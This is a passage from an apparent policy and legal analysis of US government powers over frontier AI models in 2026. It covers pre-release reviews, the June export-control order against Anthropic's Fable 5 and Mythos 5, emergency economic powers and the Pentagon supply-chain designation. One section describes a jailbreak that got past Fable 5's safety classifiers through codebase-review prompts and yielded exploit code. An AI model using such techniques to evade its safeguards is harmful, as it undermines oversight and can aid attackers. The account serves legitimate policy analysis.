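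Records of the talks over GPT-5.6 would also help, since they might show whether officials mentioned consequences, whether they removed any customer from OpenAI's list, and which of the "many changes" they insisted on. Later releases are harder to interpret from outside. OpenAI also released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in phases from September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but companies sometimes stage a release for their own reasons.

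On current evidence, the licensing view fits the two weeks of the GPT-5.6 preview better than the White House's view does, because customers needed the government's approval and the general release came only after officials were satisfied. There is much less evidence for the period since August. A company under this arrangement may be worse off than one that needs a real licence. A licensing authority normally has to publish criteria and give a decision that the applicant can challenge in court, but if the government only makes requests, there may be no decision to challenge.

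### Objections about capacity and secrecy

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, doubted that CAISI could keep up. He noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the 90-day window in the May draft would have put about six models under review at once. The 30-day window cuts that to about two, and asking for nearly finished models should save CAISI from testing the same one repeatedly. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the order came with no new money, and a shorter review may miss more. Trump seemed to share some of this doubt in September, when he told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into models this complex.

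Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss Chilson's objection but think the threat to computer security justifies a review despite its drawbacks. They add that the government will want access to powerful models anyway, and that without a formal process it will get it through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. This is a good argument for a formal process, though having one would not by itself give CAISI more testers.

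Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, expects the "behind-closed-doors" system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

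They worry partly about favouritism. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out if it did. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, also concede that helping to choose the partners lets officials favour some organisations over others.

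The White House has given only a weak defence of not sharing the framework more widely. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is stronger, because publishing the tests could show attackers what the government is worried about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which offices take part or how a company can contest a finding, but a small developer that was not invited on 4 August needs this information to decide whether to volunteer.

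## Export controls used to withdraw a model: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all users. Export controls are rules on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, and the government had never used them to take a widely used AI model off the market. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but the government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

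### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who defend computer networks. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said officials had also approved the release.

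On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut both models down that night.

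Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington almost daily from then on. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

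The U.S. lifted the controls on the basis of promises from Anthropic. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Executive Order 14409 had left such access voluntary. Anthropic describes some of these commitments as existing practice and others as new, so it is hard to say how many resulted from the order.

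### The jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Both sides agree that Amazon found one but disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's account in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak, but Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

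Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws, and that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), a source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Both accounts may be true, since hours of calls could have ended in a 90-minute deadline.

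At the end of June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said it had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all had produced the same demonstration. If that is correct, attackers could still use other models to do everything shown in Amazon's report after Fable 5 was removed. But the report contained only examples, and officials may have feared that the same prompts would find worse flaws in more important software. Anthropic maintains that the technique never gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

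*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a government might restrict a model: it would let an adversary do something new, or it has a dangerous ability, whether or not other models share it. Anthropic's defence depends on the first, narrower test. But an official also made a claim about what is new, telling Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. The two sides may have disagreed because Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials looked at what the model could do if its safeguards failed altogether.

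Anthropic took about two weeks to fix the problem. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the emergency of 12 June, but it is Anthropic's account of the testers' view, written while the company was repairing its relationship with the department they work for.

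### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans, so the company could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens in the country. Under the export regulations, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing its users' citizenship. An email address and a payment card do not show this, and an internet address shows at best where the computer is. Business accounts are even harder to check because a whole company may share one. Legion LegalTech, for example, is based in San Jose, California, but some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada.

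A wilful breach of US export law carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, so Anthropic could have been penalised even for honest mistakes. The order took effect immediately, which left Anthropic no time to check hundreds of millions of users. The exemption of 26 June avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

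This suggests that the order worked as a recall only because Anthropic did not know its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had such checks, another order like this one would leave the model available to Americans, including any criminal who knew the jailbreak. A rule that applies only to foreigners makes more sense as a protection against spies than as a remedy for an unsafe model.

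### What an is-informed letter does

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally looks up its product on a public control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use to see whether it needs a licence. BIS adds products to the list by publishing a rule.

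In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence, without having to publish the requirement or invite comments. The requirement starts when the letter arrives, and the company must then apply for a licence or stop. In August 2022, for example, the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A public rule with similar limits for the whole industry followed in October.

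Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters usually concern specific buyers and often precede public restrictions. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

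Section 4817, however, applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public comment. Four members of the US House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had done this. Commerce could hardly have completed that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days after their release. It might point to a November 2018 notice that listed artificial intelligence among possible emerging technologies, but that notice only asked for public comment on what to include.

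The other ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get it. BIS can do this without a public process. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim of such a risk some factual basis, but notes that BIS had not previously used the rule to require licences for every country and every foreign person.

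Commerce could reply that a ban covering only China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account in Paris or work through a front company in Toronto. This is a fair point about anonymous customers, but a much weaker reason for cutting off Anthropic's own British and Canadian engineers, whose identities the company knows. Lutnick reversed that part of the order after two weeks.

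On either ground, BIS can require a licence only for an export, re-export or transfer of something the regulations cover. A letter can add a licence requirement to such a transaction, but it can't make something else count as an export.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text comes back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things the government might treat as the export: the weights, the content of the answers, and access to the running model.

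The weights are the easiest case. Sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreigner inside the United States would probably be a "deemed export", because the regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of some advanced closed models to the control list, in a category for technology. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and it removed the category in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Weights can still fall under the regulations without being listed. But customers who use an API never receive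 them, so this theory covers only some of Anthropic's staff.

Commerce could cut off ordinary users only by treating access itself as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term considerably. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release because such access reveals nothing.

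The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. According to Mayer Brown, all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Such opinions are not law, and BIS warns that its advice does not bind it to grant a licence later. Still, cloud companies had relied on the opinions, and Commerce did not publicly explain why it departed from them.

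The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using on its models. Commerce could argue that if developers can extract a model's skills by asking it enough questions, then access to the model gradually transfers the technology.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, but not object code, the translated version that a computer can run. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source. As the Harvard essay argues, if the possibility of such extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make a conversation with a model one either.

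(The exclusion is narrower than it may sound. It concerns foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. It could also weaken the government's best theory, because weights, like object code, are something a computer runs and people can't read. A court that accepted the comparison might decide that even handing an engineer the weights was not a deemed export.)

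Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software, which takes software out of the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible. But Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 without giving them the software, and its terms restrict what customers may do. Mythos 5 was never available to the public. The exception is more useful for showing a difficulty in Commerce's position. If letting somebody use a model counts as releasing it, then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the order arrived. A developer that publishes its weights would have a far better claim to the exception than Anthropic.

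Rozenshtein's own suggestion, which avoids the argument about release, is that a model's answers might count as technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might qualify, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user.

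This theory seems the most promising for a government worried about hacking, but it covers only dangerous answers. An answer to a French customer's question about a recipe or taxes is not technology under any definition. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory either. It named the models rather than any type of answer, and it did not say which controlled items they would help anyone make.

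Congress has considered giving BIS the missing power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat it as a sign that existing law does not go that far. The bill is only modest evidence of this, since members may vote to clarify a power they think an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018.

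In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre serving such customers above a set threshold. BIS thus controlled the physical chips and avoided treating remote use as an export in itself. The same method would not have worked against Fable 5 running on servers in the United States, because no chip had to leave the country.

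### A customer, an engineer and an American

Suppose three people lose access on 12 June. One is a French citizen in Paris who uses Fable 5 through the API. Another is an Indian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office who can open the files containing the weights. The third is an American customer in Ohio.

| | If weights are the export | If some answers are the export | If access is the export |
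|---|---|---|---|
| French customer in Paris | Not covered | Covered for answers that contain controlled technology | Covered |
| Indian engineer in San Francisco | Covered, as a deemed export to India | Covered for answers that contain controlled technology | Covered |
| American customer in Ohio | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Commerce's case is strongest for keeping the engineer away from the weights, but that would not stop customers from using a jailbreak. It could even delay a fix because, as Rozenshtein points out, such a control might bar some of the researchers needed for the repair. To cut off the customer in Paris completely, Commerce has to argue that access is an export, which is the weakest of the three theories.

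None of the theories covers the American in Ohio, who lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A permanent resident with an Indian passport would be in the same position. But if the American flew to Paris, the access theory would apply, because the letter covered every destination outside the United States as well as every foreign person.

### What a court could do

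A company normally challenges a federal agency's decision by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. A judge can set the decision aside if the agency misread its powers, ignored evidence or gave no sensible reason. The Export Control Reform Act removes this option for decisions made under it. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and court review.

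A challenger can still argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim, but the standard is very demanding. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker challenged BIS's decision to add it to a US trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. Because the Act ruled out an ordinary challenge, the company had to show an extreme and obvious breach of the statute. The federal appeals court in Washington thought the company unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing.

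A judge reviewing the Anthropic letter would therefore ask whether Commerce's reading of "release" was so plainly wrong that Commerce had no authority at all, not whether it was the better reading. The advisory opinions would help a challenger only a little, since agencies are allowed to change their positions. The missing public process under section 4817 might be a better argument, because Congress wrote that condition into the statute. But Commerce could still rely on section 744.22.

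Anthropic could also have brought a constitutional claim, arguing that the government took away a valuable business without notice or reasons. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms, and the same appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Commerce would have replied that owning a wind farm is a property right and exporting is not. Even if the claim had succeeded, Anthropic might have won only a hearing, and its model would have stayed unavailable in the meantime.

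The other way to test the letter is to disobey it. A company facing prosecution could argue that serving a customer in Paris was never an export, and the government would have to prove every element of the crime. Most general counsels would not advise this, because prison sentences are possible.

### The lawsuit and later letters

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so the only known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

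Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This was probably weaker than Legion's claim that access is not an export at all, because Section 744.22 applies to any item under the regulations, including items with no entry of their own on the control list.

No judge decided either point. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". In practice, the agency was able to do so for 18 days, and a government that quickly withdraws a future order may also avoid a ruling.

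On 3 August, five senators wrote to the administration to ask whether it would use export controls again to restrict foreigners inside the United States, and how a company could contest such an order (US Senate, 2026). They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a developer to change a model and raise the prospect of an export control if it refuses.

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter of 12 June. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained a copy. By early December 2026, no later is-informed letter to an AI developer appeared to have become public. An order that switched off a popular model would be hard to hide, but a narrower one covering a few foreign customers or employees could easily stay secret.

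## Emergency economic powers and government contracts

An American president can also use laws written for wars, embargoes and foreign takeovers. These give the government strong power over what a company supplies to the military and how it deals with foreigners, but very little over an American company that sells a model to Americans. The government is also a large customer, and in February 2026 it tried to use its buying power to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of Claude.

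### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when necessary for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

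The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could slow a developer down indirectly. If the government claimed priority access to Amazon's or Google's computing power, Anthropic might have to wait for the capacity it rents. But the Act doesn't let the president ban a product for being dangerous. Officials also couldn't use it to seize a model's weights, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

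It is less clear whether the government could make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say it has never sold Claude for every lawful use. The government could answer that it wants the model Anthropic already supplies, with a clause removed from the contract. The government would have a much weaker case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude, since the retrained model would be a new product.

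The Act also lets officials demand information. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an order that used this power to require developers to report their largest training runs, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn about a model from such reports while it is still in training, but the reports alone can't stop it.

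Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for a time in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The government will need a further extension to issue priority orders or demand information under the Act after that date. A few sections never expire, including one on foreign-investment review and one that gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision.

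### Powers over foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June export order notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A president could therefore probably forbid Anthropic to serve customers in a particular country. The act does not cover a sale to an American customer if no foreigner has an interest in it.

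Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any medium. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are informational materials too, as Legion LegalTech did in its lawsuit over the June order. The argument is stronger for an essay or a translation than for a working cyberattack, and the exemption excludes some material that export and espionage laws already restrict.

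In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include a power to impose tariffs. A president who wanted to put tariffs on the foreign-made chips that AI companies need would now have to use another statute. The president can still block transactions under IEEPA, but judges who would not read "regulate" to include taxing may also be reluctant to read it to include licensing AI models.

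Trump used IEEPA in 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, on the technology supply chain. The order lets the Commerce Department stop Americans from buying or using information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, if the risk is too high. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Commerce might use the same power to keep a Chinese model off the American market, but according to the Harvard essay, the order was meant for imports, which makes it a poor tool against an American developer.

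The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American companies and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology. It can impose conditions, such as keeping the investor away from the technology, and the president can block or reverse a deal. These powers could stop a foreign shareholder from gaining access to a model's weights.

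| Power | Trigger | What the government can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Priority for federal contracts, allocation of supplies, information | Can't ban a product; most powers expire without renewal |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | A block on dealings that involve a foreign interest | No tariffs or limits on informational materials; doesn't cover purely domestic sales |
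| Executive Order 13873 | Risky technology from a foreign adversary's companies | A ban or conditions on its purchase or use | Aimed at imports |
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign takeover or certain smaller stakes | Conditions, a block or a forced sale | Needs a foreign investor |
| Supply-chain risk designation | A finding that a supplier could sabotage or manipulate government systems | Exclusion from certain government contracts and subcontracts | Other customers can still buy |

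### The two limits on Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, led to the first real test of supply-chain designations against an American AI developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

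Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that it already had to obey the law and that a supplier should not also get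 a veto. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

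The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act can take its case directly to the D.C.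 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both public directives on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without raising a supply-chain concern.

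Lin also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not a saboteur. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many software suppliers could try the same thing.

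Hegseth had also made procedural errors by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and not explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block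 US Supply-Risk Label*).

Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had not violated the 2018 Act or the Constitution. The title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.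 United States Department of War*.

The two rulings can both stand, since they concern different statutes, and "any person" is easier to satisfy than "an adversary". They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin saw the events as punishment for criticism, while Katsas and Rao saw them as a lawful response to a failed negotiation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The court had not answered by 20 November,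 when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### How losing government business hurts

A supply-chain designation affects Anthropic's sales through customers who also want to do business with the government. It doesn't make it illegal to sell Claude to a bank or a student. In the week after Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator moved to drop Anthropic. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with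 it.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Nobody knows how accurate the estimate was, because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring, but the company had a court's protection at the time.

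The surviving designation bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts but not on other contracts. Many may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of their defence work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

Pressure through government contracts is a poor way to deal with an unsafe model. Its strength depends on how many government customers a company has, not on how dangerous its models are. The company can still train a model and release it to everyone else. The Pentagon was also using this pressure to get Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety.

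### Political punishment or a security measure

Trump's post called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Amodei told his staff the company was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. There is less evidence that officials were trying to help a competitor. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time, but nothing in Lin's ruling suggests that Hegseth designated Anthropic for OpenAI's benefit. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

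The government's best argument is that a military can't depend on a supplier that might object to how it fights. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and complains that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" such a supplier creates. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which would be alarming in a battle. Hegseth's order of 9 January also applied to every AI supplier, so the demand itself did not single out Anthropic.

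These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but they don't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the army could not buy it for its accounts department. The black-box problem doesn't explain why the government targeted Anthropic either, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, which would be odd if the government really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

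Lin saw a similar contradiction in Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. This argument is less convincing, because a government can badly need a company's product and still distrust the company.

The measures of 27 February therefore look much more like punishment than precaution. The section 4713 designation is a closer call, because it is narrower and two of the three appeals judges accepted the security case for it. Trump appointed both, but the dissenter, Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. The outcome may depend on whether Congress meant "supply-chain risk" to include a supplier that openly refuses the government's terms. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that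 the ruling widens the term and leaves contractors unsure what it covers. If the ruling stands, a later administration could use the same reading against a developer whose politics it dislikes, as long as it could also point to a contract dispute.

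## State AI laws and lawsuits that seek to stop a developer

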